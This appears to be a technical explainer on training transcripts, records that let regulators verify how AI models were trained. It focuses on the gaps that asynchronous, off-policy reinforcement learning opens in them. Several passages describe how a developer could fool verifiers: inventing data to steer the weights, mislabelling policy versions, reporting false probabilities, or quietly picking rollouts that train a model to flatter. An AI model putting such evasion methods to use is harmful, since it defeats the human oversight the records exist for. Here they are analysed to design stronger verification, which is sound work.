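# Training transcripts for asynchronous, off-policy and distributed reinforcement learning

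## What is a training transcript, and what does it assume about the data?

A training transcript is a record that a developer keeps while training a machine-learning model and later shows to an outsider, who can use it to check how the model was trained. It contains the run's settings, the training data in the order it was used, and copies of the model's weights (the numbers that training adjusts) from various points in the run. The developer, who makes claims about the run, is called the prover, and the party that checks those claims, such as a regulator or another government, is called the verifier.

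Researchers designed training transcripts for runs in which the data exists before training begins. Pre-training, the first stage in building a language model, fits this assumption well because the developer gathers the text and then trains the model on it. Reinforcement learning, which usually comes later, fits it badly. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes reinforcement learning as rewarding a model for desirable outputs and penalising it for undesirable ones. The model itself, or a slightly older copy of it, usually writes those outputs during the run, so the data depends on the weights, which are in turn updated using the data.

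### A small example

Suppose a developer wants a language model to get better at arithmetic. Given a question, the model assigns a probability to each possible next token (a word or a piece of one). This makes the model a *policy*, a rule that assigns a probability to every possible action. The weights at the start of the training run are policy version 0, and each change to them produces the next version.

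One process, the *actor*, loads version 0 and samples four answers to the question "What is 17 × 24?" It gets 408, 398, 418 and 398. A checking program assigns the *reward*, 1 for the right answer and 0 for a wrong one. An answer together with its reward is a *rollout*. A second process, the *learner*, turns the four rollouts into an *update*, a small change to the weights that makes well-rewarded answers more probable. In a simple form the update is

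$$W_{v+1} = W_v + \eta \,\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(r_i-\bar r)\,\nabla_W \log \pi_{W_v}(a_i)$$

Here $W_v$ stands for the weights of version $v$, $\eta$ for the step size, $N$ for the number of answers, $r_i$ for the reward of answer $a_i$, $\bar r$ for the average reward, and $\pi_{W_v}(a_i)$ for the probability that version $v$ assigns to $a_i$. The average reward in the example is 0.25, so in the update that produces version 1, the correct answer's term in the sum is multiplied by +0.75 and each wrong answer's term by −0.25.

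The next update needs four more answers. If the actor loads version 1 before generating them, the learner updates version 1 using answers from version 1, and the training is *on-policy*. If the actor is still running version 0, the learner updates version 1 using answers from version 0, and the training is *off-policy*. Version 0 is then the *behaviour policy* of those answers. Their *lag*, the number of updates between the behaviour policy and the version being updated, is one.

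Two more terms concern the record. A *checkpoint* is a saved copy of the weights. The developer in the example might save one after every second update, and so keep versions 0, 2 and 4. A *commitment* is a published hash, a short string that a standard function computes from a file. Changing one digit of one answer produces a different hash, and nobody can feasibly find a second file with the same one. A developer who publishes the hash of the answers on Monday therefore cannot swap them on Tuesday, although outsiders learn nothing of the contents. (If the contents are short enough to guess, the developer first mixes in a secret random string.)

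### Re-running the training in pieces

The modern transcript grew out of a method for settling disputes over who owns a model. In *Proof-of-Learning*, Jia, Yaghini and colleagues (2021) started from the observation that a thief who copies a finished model gets only the final weights, while the true owner can also show the training steps that produced them.

Before each pass through the dataset, the training program randomly assigns the examples to batches. At every step, the prover logs which examples went into the batch, a hash of those examples, and the current settings. It also saves the weights every $k$ steps. After the run, the prover encrypts this log so that only the verifier can read it, signs it and publishes it, ideally with a timestamp.

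The verifier begins at the beginning. Either the starting weights pass a statistical test of having come from the claimed random distribution, or they come with a proof of their own from an earlier run. Next the verifier measures how far the weights moved between neighbouring checkpoints and, for each pass through the data, picks out the $Q$ largest movements. Honest updates tend to be small, whereas a forger who leaps towards the stolen weights leaves a big one. For each chosen segment the verifier compares the data with the logged hashes, loads the saved weights $W_t$, and repeats the $k$ updates on the logged batches in the logged order. This yields the verifier's own version of the next checkpoint, $W'_{t+k}$. The segment passes if

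$$d(W'_{t+k},\,W_{t+k}) \le \delta$$

where $d$ is a measure of distance between two sets of weights, such as the Euclidean distance, and $\delta$ is a tolerance.

The tolerance is needed because hardware noise keeps a re-run from producing exactly the same numbers. Jia and colleagues set it between the largest error that an honest re-run produces and the distance between two models that different parties trained independently on the same data. In their tests on a small image classifier, repeating a single step gave an error of about 0.1% of that distance. Repeating the entire run gave about 95%, which would make the honest owner look like someone who hadn't trained the model. Short segments are therefore necessary, and they also reduce the verifier's work. With 390 steps in a pass, a checkpoint every 39 steps and one segment checked per pass, the verifier repeats a tenth of the training.

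The method has proved less resistant to forgery than its designers hoped. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) cites Fang and colleagues, who found systemic vulnerabilities in the method, and lists its robustness and its scaling to the largest models as open problems.

In the arithmetic example, the verifier would load version 0, apply the two logged batches of answers, and compare the result with the saved version 2. The segment would pass if the distance between them was small. The calculation does not depend on who wrote the answers. Jia and colleagues had no reason to ask who produced the data, because their procedure takes as input a dataset that is complete before the first training step.

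### From ownership to oversight

Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, put the same machinery to a different use. In this proposal governments want to know whether anyone is training large models in breach of agreed rules, and developers must account for the weights that inspectors find logged on their chips. They do so with a training transcript

$$T = \{M, D, \mathcal{W}\}$$

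in which $M$ holds everything needed to reproduce the run apart from the data (hyperparameters, random seed, loss function), $D$ is the ordered sequence of training batches, and $\mathcal{W}$ is a collection of intermediate checkpoints.

Shavit calls the resulting problem *proof-of-training-transcript*. A solution consists of a procedure the prover follows while training and reporting, and a test the verifier applies. The test must accept a true transcript with probability above $1-\delta_1$, for some small $\delta_1$. A spoof is a transcript that differs substantially from the true one in its settings or its data, where the difference in data is the number of examples inserted and deleted. The protocol is *J-efficient* if the test takes at most time $J$. It is *F-hard* if no method running in less than time $F$ can produce spoofs that the test accepts with probability above $1-\delta_2$.

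This is a stricter requirement than proof-of-learning, chiefly because the adversary is different. Jia and colleagues considered a thief who has the final weights but not the training path, and who gains nothing from a forgery that takes more compute than honest training. Shavit considered a developer who trained the model and so knows the true path. A government hiding a forbidden run might also be willing to spend twice the compute on a convincing cover story, so it is no longer enough to show that forgery takes as much compute as training. The verifier also needs the path the developer actually took, or one very close to it, whereas any valid path to the weights would be enough to rule out a thief. Shavit defined the problem and left provably secure solutions to others.

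Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023), in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, address a narrower version, *proof-of-training-data*, which covers the data but not the hyperparameters. Their definition requires the verifier to reject every feasible spoof with high probability, whereas Shavit's wording, if $\delta_2$ is small, would allow a forger to succeed nine times in ten. Choi and colleagues concede that their own heuristic tools do not provably meet this requirement.

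One of those tools works because a language model predicts a passage unusually well for a while after training on it. The verifier can therefore test whether a checkpoint shows signs of recent training on the data that supposedly produced it. In experiments with the 124-million-parameter GPT-2, the test detected checkpoints that the prover had interpolated rather than trained, and it gave a close upper bound on how much of the declared data the prover had skipped. It could not detect undeclared data, because the verifier does not know which passages to test. To find such data, the verifier still has to re-run segments of training.

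### Committing to the data before the run

The most dangerous forgeries use data invented for the purpose. Someone who has the current weights can construct a batch, or rearrange an existing one, so that the update moves the weights in almost any direction they choose. A developer with a forbidden model could use this method to try to fabricate a legitimate-looking training run that ends at the same weights.

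A commitment made before the run takes this option away. Shavit suggests that the prover publish a hash of the settings and the training batches at the start. At that moment the weights that each batch will act on do not yet exist, so the prover has nothing to aim at. Choi and colleagues go a step further and let the dataset determine its own order. The prover applies a public hash function $H$ to each of the $n$ examples, which gives the hashes $h_1$ to $h_n$, joins these end to end with a random number $\rho$ (the bars below stand for joining), and hashes the whole again:

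$$s = H(h_1 \,\|\, h_2 \,\|\, \dots \,\|\, h_n \,\|\, \rho)$$

The seed $s$ then generates both the starting weights and the order of the data. Changing one bit of one example changes the seed and therefore the entire order. The prover thus cannot alter the data afterwards and leave the rest of the transcript unchanged. Choi and colleagues report that their new tests use 1.3% of the original training compute.

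All of this assumes that the dataset is complete before training begins. Shavit noted that "it is not obvious how to extend this approach to online learning settings", such as reinforcement learning in which the model produces its data during training. In the arithmetic example, the developer cannot commit on the first day to the answers that version 50 will write, because version 50 will itself be the result of training on earlier versions' answers.

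Choi and colleagues' protocol can handle datasets that reach the prover one after another. Each dataset can generate a new seed, provided that it is too large for the prover to search through its possible orders. This method does not extend to small batches of rollouts, because four answers, for example, have only 24 orders. The seed also has no effect on who produced the data, so a prover who holds the current weights while the batch is being assembled is again in the best position to forge. Choi and colleagues therefore state that their protocol does not apply to online or reinforcement learning.

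A developer can commit in advance to the questions, the reward program, the sampling settings, the random seeds and the starting weights, but not to the answers. If every machine repeated every calculation exactly and in the same order, these inputs would determine the answers, and committing to them would be as good as committing to the data. Real systems meet neither condition. A tiny numerical difference can change one sampled token, and with it the rest of the answer. When the actor and learner each run at their own pace, the policy version that generates each answer also depends on the machines' timing, which no one can commit to beforehand.

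Later proposals have kept the exception. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) also relies on re-running training between checkpoints, and a footnote rules out one of its safeguards when training generates its data iteratively. In *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible*, Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang (2026) have the developer commit to the dataset, weights and architecture before the run. They list reinforcement learning among the cases their design does not yet cover.

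### Why an inspector would want to know

Shavit lists properties that a rule could address, including total compute, the content of the training data, performance on benchmarks, and the fraction of training steps that used reinforcement learning. The list also allows rules that combine these properties, such as one requiring a model with more than a certain amount of reinforcement learning on code generation to stay below a certain score on specified tests. Such a rule works only to the extent that the verifier can tell which steps were reinforcement learning and what went into them.

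Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2025), in *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute*, expect that verifiable records could reveal whether a model underwent reinforcement learning, but say that knowing only this "may not be very useful". They hope research will show how safety depends on particular training methods, so that inspectors can ask better questions. This seems right, and it means the record needs more than a count of steps, because inspectors will want to know what the model practised on and what earned a reward.

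*The Hidden Cost of Thinking* (Morrison, Smith and Strubell, 2026) details the resources used to build Olmo 3, a family of open language models. The final post-training run for the larger reasoning model (preference optimisation followed by reinforcement learning) took about 97,000 GPU-hours, roughly 8% of the total, while the base model took 1.12 million. Yet across the family, reinforcement learning improved on the preceding stage by 5 to 6 points on tests of complex reasoning and 8 to 13 on instruction following. The actors used 87% of the energy in this post-training to generate rollouts, so a transcript that covered only the learner's updates would leave out most of the activity.

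### Three separate claims

A developer who presents a reinforcement learning transcript makes at least three claims, and evidence for one may not support another.

1. The learner computed the update correctly from the recorded batch.
2. The stated policy versions sampled the data in that batch.
3. Nobody silently dropped data, or picked it to suit, on its way to the learner.

Proof-of-learning addresses the claim that the computation was correct, and its tools have improved a good deal. In *Training Witnesses*, Liu and Sharma (2026) built a system that writes a record for every update, containing a hash of the batch and compact fingerprints of the weights and optimiser state before and after the update. Each record incorporates the previous one, so a later alteration breaks the chain, and the system replays a random sample of updates to check them. On language models of up to 2 billion parameters,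 with 1% of updates replayed, the system lengthened training by at most 19%. It also commits to each batch as the run reaches it, so it doesn't need the whole dataset in advance, which makes it attractive for reinforcement learning. But Liu and Sharma tested the system on pre-training, and they say that it covers only the training process, not how a batch came to exist.

A transcript can be wrong about where the data came from even when its arithmetic is correct. Suppose the developer labels four answers as the work of version 1 when version 0 or a stronger model wrote them. The simple update formula above uses the answers, their rewards and the weights of the version being updated, but not the identity of the model that wrote the answers. A verifier who repeats the update from the recorded batch will therefore get the recorded weights whether or not the label is true.

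Selection is even harder to detect. Suppose version 1 writes forty answers and the developer forwards only four to the learner: two correct ones that flatter the user and two wrong ones that do not. Version 1 did write all four answers, and the learner computes the update correctly. The model still becomes more inclined to flatter, even though the reward program does not score flattery. Some filtering is ordinary practice, and a transcript can declare the rule used. The Olmo 3 developers, for example, discarded questions that the model already answered correctly too often to learn much from. The problem is selection that the developer does not declare. The skipped-data test of Choi and colleagues cannot detect it, because the test looks for data that the prover declared but did not train on, and the thirty-six missing answers were never declared.

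## Why do actors sample with old versions of the policy?

Actors sample with old versions of the policy because they would otherwise have to wait for new ones. In a synchronous loop, every actor loads the same version, samples its share of the data and stops. Once the last actor finishes, the learner computes the update and sends out the new version, and the actors start again. *Distributed Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Samsami and Alimadad, 2020) describes one such method, A2C, in which a coordinator changes the shared weights only after all the workers have finished. Such a run would be easy for an inspector to follow, since every update to version 7 uses data from version 7.

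The price is idle machines. Suppose that three actors need 8 seconds each and a fourth, whose game is slow to restart, needs 20. The learner then takes 10 seconds over the update. Of the 30 seconds in each round, the three fast actors work for 8 and the learner for 10. (Language models have the same trouble, because some answers are much longer than others.)

*IMPALA* (Espeholt, Soyer and colleagues, 2018) measured this loss of speed on two tasks in DeepMind Lab, a set of 3D game environments. A synchronous system that waited for all the games after every step processed 13,000 frames per second on one task, but only 5,500 on another, whose episodes vary in length and restart slowly. Without its GPU, the same system still processed 5,000 frames per second on the slow task, which suggests that the GPU had been mostly idle. When the actors waited for one another only after a longer stretch of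 play, the rate on the slow task rose to 17,500 without a GPU, compared with 20,500 for actors that did not wait at all.

When episodes are long, it is impractical for the learner to wait for actors to finish them with the latest policy. OpenAI Five, which beat the world champions at the video game Dota 2 in 2019, trained on games that could take two hours. Berner, Brockman and colleagues (2021) point out in *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* that if the learner had waited for whole games from the latest version, it could have made only one update every two hours.

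### Workers that send gradients

Early systems avoided the wait by letting each worker update the weights whenever it was ready. *Massively Parallel Methods for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Nair, Srinivasan and colleagues, 2015) describes one such system, Gorila, which learned to play Atari games. A central server, spread over 31 machines, held the master copy of the weights. Each of 100 workers copied those weights, played, drew a batch from its stored experience and computed a *gradient*, the direction in which that batch would move the weights. By the time the gradient reached the server, other workers might have changed the master copy. The server discarded gradients older than a set limit and applied the rest. On most games, Gorila matched the scores of a single-GPU system about ten times faster.

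*Asynchronous Methods for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Mnih, Puigdomènech Badia and colleagues, 2016) introduced A3C, which runs the workers as parallel threads on one machine. The threads share a single set of weights. Each thread copies the weights, plays a few steps, computes a gradient on its copy and applies it to the shared weights. The threads do not lock the weights while writing, so one can overwrite part of another's change. On average over seven Atari games, A3C reached a reference score 12.5 times as fast with 16 threads as with one.

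Both designs complicate the transcript. The worker computed its gradient on its own copy of the weights, so a verifier repeating the calculation needs that copy as well as the master weights that the gradient later changed. In A3C, the copy may not match any numbered version, because one thread can read the weights while another is halfway through writing them.

### Actors that send trajectories

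IMPALA moves the gradient calculation to the learner and leaves the actors to gather data. One cycle of an actor goes as follows.

1. The actor copies the learner's latest weights.
2. It plays $n$ steps with those weights (100 in the DeepMind Lab experiments), even if the learner publishes newer ones in the meantime.
3. It puts the resulting *trajectory* in a queue. The trajectory contains the states, actions and rewards, the probabilities that the actor's policy gave to the actions, and the contents of the network's short-term memory at the first step.
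4. It copies the latest weights again and plays on.

Meanwhile, the learner repeatedly takes a batch of trajectories from the queue (32 in the standard set-up) and computes an update. The actors and the learner don't wait for each other as long as the queue holds enough data.

One batch can hold trajectories from several policy versions. For example, suppose the learner finishes an update every 10 seconds and uses three trajectories for each. A large pool of actors keeps it supplied, and three of them, A, B and C, finish trajectories at about the same time.

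| Time | Actors | Learner |
|---|---|---|
| 3 s | C copies version 0 and starts a slow game | Working on version 1 |
| 10 s | | Publishes version 1 |
| 14 s | B copies version 1 | Working on version 2 |
| 20 s | | Publishes version 2 |
| 21 s | A copies version 2 | Working on version 3 |
| 27–29 s | C, B and A queue their trajectories | Working on version 3 |
| 30 s | | Publishes version 3 and takes the three trajectories as its next batch |

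The learner now updates version 3 with data from versions 0, 1 and 2, at lags of 3, 2 and 1. If B had started at 9 seconds instead of 14, it would have copied version 0, and the batch would have held two versions instead of three.

A single episode can also span several policy versions, which makes it a *mixed-version rollout*. When a game lasts longer than 100 steps, the actor continues it in the next trajectory with newer weights, but the short-term memory it carries over was computed with the older weights.

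### Correcting for the lag

Old data biases the learner's updates because it contains too many of the actions that were more likely under the old policy and too few of those that are more likely under the current one. The usual remedy is to weight each action by its *importance ratio*, which is its probability under the current policy divided by its probability under the behaviour policy. Espeholt and colleagues' correction, V-trace, uses two capped versions of this ratio.

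IMPALA's learner trains a value function alongside the policy. The value $V(x)$ is an estimate of the total reward still to come from state $x$, with each further step's reward multiplied by another factor of $\gamma$, a discount slightly below 1. Write $\pi$ for the learner's current policy and $\mu$ for the behaviour policy. For a trajectory that begins at step $s$ and contains states $x_t$, actions $a_t$ and rewards $r_t$, V-trace sets the value of the first state a target of

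$$y_s = V(x_s) + \sum_{t=s}^{s+n-1} \gamma^{t-s}\Big(\prod_{i=s}^{t-1} c_i\Big)\,\rho_t\,\big(r_t + \gamma V(x_{t+1}) - V(x_t)\big)$$

$$w_t = \frac{\pi(a_t|x_t)}{\mu(a_t|x_t)}, \qquad \rho_t = \min(w_t,\ \bar\rho), \qquad c_t = \min(w_t,\ \bar c)$$

where $w_t$ is the importance ratio at step $t$, and $\bar\rho$ and $\bar c$ are the caps, with $\bar\rho \ge \bar c$. The last bracket in the first line measures how much better a step turned out than the value function predicted. The target adds up these errors along the trajectory, and the product in front of each (equal to 1 for the first step) controls how far a late error can influence an early state. If the two policies are identical and the caps are at least 1, all the ratios equal 1, and the target is simply the discounted rewards plus the discounted value of the final state.

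The learner moves $V(x_s)$ towards $y_s$. It changes the policy in the direction

$$\rho_s\,\nabla \log \pi(a_s|x_s)\,\big(r_s + \gamma y_{s+1} - V(x_s)\big)$$

and adds a small bonus for keeping the policy varied. This resembles the simple update in the arithmetic example, with the value function in place of the average reward and the capped ratio in front.

The two caps do different jobs. Without $\bar c$, the product of ratios could explode: a ratio of 1.1 at each of 100 steps multiplies to almost 14,000. A cap of 1 keeps the product from ever exceeding 1. The choice of $\bar c$ affects how fast the value function converges, but not what it converges to. That depends on $\bar\rho$. The value function converges to that of the policy

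$$\pi_{\bar\rho}(a|x) = \frac{\min\big(\bar\rho\,\mu(a|x),\ \pi(a|x)\big)}{\sum_b \min\big(\bar\rho\,\mu(b|x),\ \pi(b|x)\big)}$$

where the sum runs over all the actions $b$ available in the state. With no cap this is the current policy $\pi$, and as the cap approaches zero it becomes the behaviour policy $\mu$. Take a state with two actions, to which the old policy gives probabilities of 0.2 and 0.8 and the current policy 0.6 and 0.4. With $\bar\rho = 1$ the two minima are 0.2 and 0.4, so the learner ends up valuing a policy that chooses the first action a third of the time. The old version thus influences what the learner learns, even after the correction.

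The convergence proof for V-trace assumes that the behaviour policy is fixed, that the table of states is finite, and that every state is visited infinitely often. None of these assumptions holds when a neural network learns from a changing mix of policy versions, so the evidence that V-trace works in practice comes from experiments. Espeholt and colleagues capped the importance weights at 1 after finding that $\bar\rho = 1$ worked better than 10 or 100.

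In an example episode with two steps, $\gamma = 0.9$ and the value function gives 0.5 for the first state, 0.6 for the second and 0 for the end of the game.

| Step | Reward | Probability from the actor | Probability from the learner | Ratio | Capped at 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 3 | 1 |

The target for the first state is

$$y_0 = 0.5 + 0.5\,(0 + 0.9 \times 0.6 - 0.5) + 0.9 \times 0.5 \times 1 \times (1 - 0.6) = 0.70$$

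Without correction, the target would be 0.90, the discounted reward the episode earned. The correction lowers it because the current policy is only half as likely as the old one to take the first action. With the ratios but without the caps, the target would be 1.06, more than the episode earned, because the ratio of 3 inflates the second step's contribution.

### A number in place of the old weights

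V-trace's update depends on the behaviour policy only through the probability it gave to each action taken. Once the actor has recorded those probabilities, the learner no longer needs the weights that produced them. At IMPALA's highest reported speed, 250,000 frames per second, the learner produced about five new versions of the policy a second (each batch held 128 trajectories of 100 steps, at four frames to a step). A developer who cares only about training would have little reason to store them all.

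A verifier can repeat an update more easily under this arrangement than in Gorila or A3C, because the learner's state before the update and the recorded batch are enough, without the actors' weights. But to link the data to an old version of the policy, the verifier now relies on numbers that the actor reported.

Suppose the record gives the first action in the example a probability of 0.25 instead of 0.5. The ratio becomes 1 and the target rises from 0.70 to 0.90. If the learner trained on the false number, repeating the update will not expose it, just as it would not expose a false version label. Repeating the update is an even weaker check on the second action, because any reported probability above 0 and up to 0.6 gives a ratio of at least 1, which the cap reduces to 1, so the update is the same. To test the reported probabilities, the verifier would have to recompute them with version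 0 from the same states and memory contents, which is possible only if the developer kept version 0 or can reconstruct it.

### What the lag buys and what it costs

IMPALA processed 250,000 frames per second with 500 CPUs and one GPU, while a distributed version of A3C processed between 46,000 and 50,000 with 200 CPUs and no GPU. IMPALA therefore processed about twice as many frames per CPU. On a set of 30 tasks, it took about 10 hours to reach the performance that A3C approached after seven and a half days.

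Espeholt and colleagues tested how much of this depended on the correction by training agents on five tasks with each of three methods: V-trace, the ratio applied only to the policy update, and no correction. The scores below are each method's final rewards, averaged over its three best settings.

| Task | V-trace | Ratio in policy update only | No correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Water maze | 46.8 | 51.8 | 40.3 |
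| Keys and doors | 32.9 | 35.9 | 29.1 |
| Laser tag | 31.3 | 25.4 | 5.0 |
| Finding goals | 229.2 | 215.8 | 94.9 |
| Collecting fruit | 43.8 | 43.7 | 16.1 |

Without correction, even the modest lag of normal operation seriously hurt performance on three of the five tasks. At that lag, the simpler correction did about as well as V-trace, the full correction, but V-trace did best on four tasks when half of each batch came from stored, older experience. In a separate test, the researchers controlled the lag themselves and found that performance degraded less with V-trace than without it as the lag grew.

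Berner and colleagues instead kept the lag small. In an early design for OpenAI Five, the actors played entire games before sending any data to the learner. The data could be several hours and thousands of gradient steps old when the learner used it, and its gradients were often useless or harmful. In the final design, the actors sent data after every 256 actions, about once a minute, then fetched new weights and continued the same game. A typical game has about 20,000 actions, or nearly 80 such pieces, so dozens of versions of the policy could contribute to one game.

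The OpenAI Five team measured the effect of lag by making the actors hold their data in a queue before sending it, and lengthening the queue from run to run. These runs covered roughly the first week of training at an eighth of the scale of a later full run. A lag of about 8 versions slowed learning significantly, although it amounted to only a few minutes in a project that lasted months. The final system aimed for a lag between 0 and 1. These lags are measured in a different unit from IMPALA's, since OpenAI Five published a version only after every 32 gradient steps. Eight versions therefore means 256 changes to the weights, so a transcript that reports a lag has to define what counts as a version.

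Reusing data also hurt learning. The team varied the number of actors while keeping the learner the same, which changed how often the learner used each piece of data. Using the same data two or three times halved the speed of learning. With an eighth of the usual actors, when measured reuse was about 6.3, the agent stopped improving at a very low level of skill. Removing actors also meant fewer games and less varied data, which may explain part of the harm. The best result came from doubling the actors, which brought reuse down to 0.57 and left much of the data unused. Even at an average reuse of 1, the learner's random draws used some samples twice and others never, so unused data in a transcript is not by itself a sign of cheating.

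Lag can be harmful, but eliminating it can make training much slower. Berner and colleagues did a synchronous run with zero lag and no sample reuse. It learned about as well per update as their asynchronous run, but the asynchronous run reached the same level of skill nearly three times as fast in real time. On these figures, a developer who agreed to train synchronously for an inspector's benefit would wait almost three times as long for an equally skilled agent.

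The team could set targets for lag and rate of reuse but could not control either exactly. During the main training run, reuse varied between 0.8 and 2.7 as the relative speeds of groups of machines changed. A verifier could learn the developer's targets from the settings in a transcript, but could find the lag of a particular batch only from a log made during the run.

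## What happens when several versions of a language model write one answer?

Language-model developers had the same problem with answers of very uneven length that the builders of IMPALA had with slow games. A reasoning model may need a few hundred tokens for one question and tens of thousands for another. *AReaL* (Fu, Gao and colleagues, 2025) describes a typical batch as 128 questions with 16 answers to each. In a synchronous loop, the learner cannot start until the longest of those 2,048 answers is complete. The presentation slides for *AReaL* show a batch in which one answer takes two hours and the rest take ten minutes. A GPU with only short answers to write would be idle for 110 minutes.

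The GPU still writing the long answer is also underused. A GPU writes many answers side by side, and adding one more takes little extra time. *PipelineRL* (Piché, Kamalloo and colleagues, 2025) measured a 7-billion-parameter model on one GPU and found that output per second kept rising until the GPU was writing about 256 answers at once. As the short answers finish, only a few long ones remain and the GPU's output per second falls. Adding GPUs helps less and less, because each one then has fewer answers to write. Generation takes 70–80% of the time in a typical on-policy run, according to *RollVerify* (Yao, Tan and colleagues, 2026), so this waste lengthens the run substantially.

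Some developers first let the actors write the next batch while the learner trained on the last one. Fu and colleagues point out that these systems still waited for the longest answer in every batch. To avoid that wait, an actor has to start a new answer whenever an old one finishes, so it has many half-written answers when a new policy version arrives. It can abandon them, finish them with the old weights, or load the new weights and continue from the same word, which produces mixed-version rollouts.

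By 2026 asynchronous training was common among developers who publish their methods. The Chinese company DeepSeek reports in *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) that it uses asynchronous training for nearly all its reinforcement learning tasks. *Li²SAO* (Bai, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the retailer JD.com, describes asynchronous reinforcement learning as becoming "a mainstream paradigm". We can infer little from these reports about companies that keep their methods secret.

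Asynchronous training does not always mix model versions within an answer. *Adaptive Scheduling Pipeline for Multi-Instance Asynchronous Reinforcement Learning* (Chikhi, Zuin and colleagues, 2026) describes actors that finish their current set of answers before they load new weights. The system reduces the waiting this causes by predicting the length of each answer and grouping questions whose answers should be about equally long. An inspector of an asynchronous run therefore still has to find out what happened to unfinished answers when new weights arrived.

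### Changing the weights in the middle of an answer

AReaL, the system that Fu and colleagues built, interrupts its actors each time the learner produces a new version.

1. The learner saves the new weights, and a controller tells the actors to load them.
2. Each actor stops all the answers it is writing and loads the new weights.
3. It throws away the intermediate results that the old weights had computed for the unfinished answers, and computes them again with the new weights.
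4. It continues each answer from the token where it stopped, until the answer ends or another version arrives.

PPO, a widely used update rule, assumes that a single old policy wrote the whole answer, so an answer written by several versions breaks this assumption. Fu and colleagues prove that for any such answer there is a single behaviour policy equivalent to the versions that wrote it. One such policy acts like version 7 up to the first interruption, like version 8 up to the second, and so on. This is enough for the learner, because each token still has a well-defined probability under the policy that sampled it. It is of little use to a verifier, because the policy switches versions wherever the interruptions occurred, so two answers in one batch can have different behaviour policies, and neither has to match any checkpoint.

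AReaL's update rule uses those probabilities token by token. It maximises the average of

$$\sum_t \frac{\pi_{\text{prox}}(a_t)}{\pi_{\text{behav}}(a_t)}\,\min\big(u_t A_t,\ \text{clip}(u_t,\,1-\epsilon,\,1+\epsilon)\,A_t\big),\qquad u_t=\frac{\pi_\theta(a_t)}{\pi_{\text{prox}}(a_t)}$$

Here $\pi_\theta$ is the policy being trained, $A_t$ measures how much better the answer did than expected, and $\pi_{\text{behav}}(a_t)$ is the probability that token $a_t$ had under the version that wrote it. $\pi_{\text{prox}}$ is the model just before the update step. The clip removes the incentive to move far from $\pi_{\text{prox}}$ in one step. Ordinary PPO would clip around $\pi_{\text{behav}}$ instead, and Fu and colleagues argue that this would pull the model back towards old and weaker versions.

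PipelineRL changes the weights more often. Its learner sends out a new version after every update, and each actor checks for one between tokens. The actor pauses briefly to receive the weights over a fast network, then writes the next token with them. Piché and colleagues call this an *in-flight weight update*. Every long answer therefore begins with tokens from the oldest versions and ends with tokens from the newest. The largest lag, in versions, is roughly the time it takes to write the longest answer divided by the time per update. If the longest answer takes ten minutes and an update takes thirty seconds, the answer's first token will be about 20 versions old when the answer is complete. In the main experiments, which trained a 7-billion-parameter model on mathematics with 1,024 answers per update, some tokens were more than 50,000 answers, or about 49 updates, behind the learner.

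The method also works for much larger models. *INTELLECT-3* (Senghaas, Obeid and colleagues, 2025) used it to train a 106-billion-parameter model on up to 512 GPUs. A coordinating program repeatedly checks whether the learner has a new version ready. When it does, the actors pause, receive the new version and continue their answers. The program also discards any rollout written by too many versions. The transcript would have to record this rule, like any other filter.

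*Agents* alternate between writing commands and reading the results, so the break between steps is a more natural place to change the weights. Bai and colleagues trained models to repair software in runs of up to 300 turns or one hour. Their system can load new weights between two steps of a run, so version 8 might write the agent's fortieth command and version 9 its forty-first. For each step, the system records the exact tokens and the probability of each. The exact tokens matter because the same text can often be split into tokens in several ways, and the recorded probabilities apply to only one of these splits.

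These boundaries would be easier for a verifier to handle than interruptions in mid-sentence. But no policy generates the command results between steps, and the agent software compresses long histories to fit the model's context limit. To recompute the probabilities at step 41, the verifier would need the model's exact input at that step, which may differ from the full text of steps 1 to 40.

### The key-value cache

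So far, a mixed-version answer looks like several short answers joined end to end, each written by a different version of the model. Whether a verifier can treat it that way depends on the intermediate results that AReaL discards at each interruption.

A language model writes one token at a time, and each new token depends on all the earlier ones. In each attention layer, the part of the network that connects tokens to one another, the model computes two lists of numbers for every token $i$: a *key* $k_i$ and a *value* $z_i$. For the token at position $t$ it also computes a *query* $q_t$, and combines the values as follows (leaving out a constant scaling factor):

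$$o_t=\sum_{i\le t}\alpha_{t,i}\,z_i,\qquad \alpha_{t,i}=\frac{\exp(q_t\cdot k_i)}{\sum_{j\le t}\exp(q_t\cdot k_j)}$$

The keys and values of earlier tokens stay the same as the answer grows, so the actor stores them in a *key-value cache* instead of recomputing them for every new token.

When version 9 takes over an answer that versions 7 and 8 began, the cache holds keys and values that those versions computed, which differ from the ones version 9 would compute. AReaL discards and recomputes them. PipelineRL can do the same, but Piché and colleagues chose to keep the old cache because recomputing it slows generation. The system in *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* also keeps it. It can halt an answer at any token, save the cache while the learner uses the same GPUs, and then resume with the new weights.

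If the cache is kept when the weights change, version 9 attends to keys and values computed by versions 7 and 8. Its probabilities therefore differ from those it would give if it read the same text from the beginning, and no single checkpoint reproduces them. A verifier can still recover them by running the same versions in the same order. Version 7 processes the question and the first part of the answer, version 8 processes the second part using version 7's cache, and version 9 processes the last part using the cache from both. The table compares this with the simpler case, for a verifier who wants to check only the last part.

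| | Cache recomputed at each change | Old cache kept |
|---|---|---|
| Checkpoints needed | 9 | 7, 8 and 9, in order |
| Effect if the log misplaces the change from 7 to 8 | None | Alters the probabilities in the last part |

A verifier who loads only version 9 will therefore find small discrepancies even in an accurate log if the system kept its cache. The verifier could accept larger discrepancies, but that would also make it easier for a dishonest developer to cheat. The developer should at least record in the log whether the actors kept the cache, since the tokens and version labels look the same either way.

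The developer could also save the cache. In *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* the main part of the cache takes 890 bytes per token, which is small compared with earlier models. An answer of 32,000 tokens would need about 28 megabytes, and a single update with a batch of 2,048 such answers would need about 58 gigabytes. The system instead deletes each answer's saved state when the answer is complete. The verifier would still need the old versions of the model to check a saved cache, as it would to check the probabilities that IMPALA's actors report.

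DeepSeek's model is a *mixture of experts*, in which a router sends each token through a few of many sub-networks. When the learner trains on a mixed-version answer, it joins the router's choices from each stretch of generation and reuses them instead of letting the current weights choose again. A verifier who repeats the update therefore needs those choices, made by older versions of the model, as an input.

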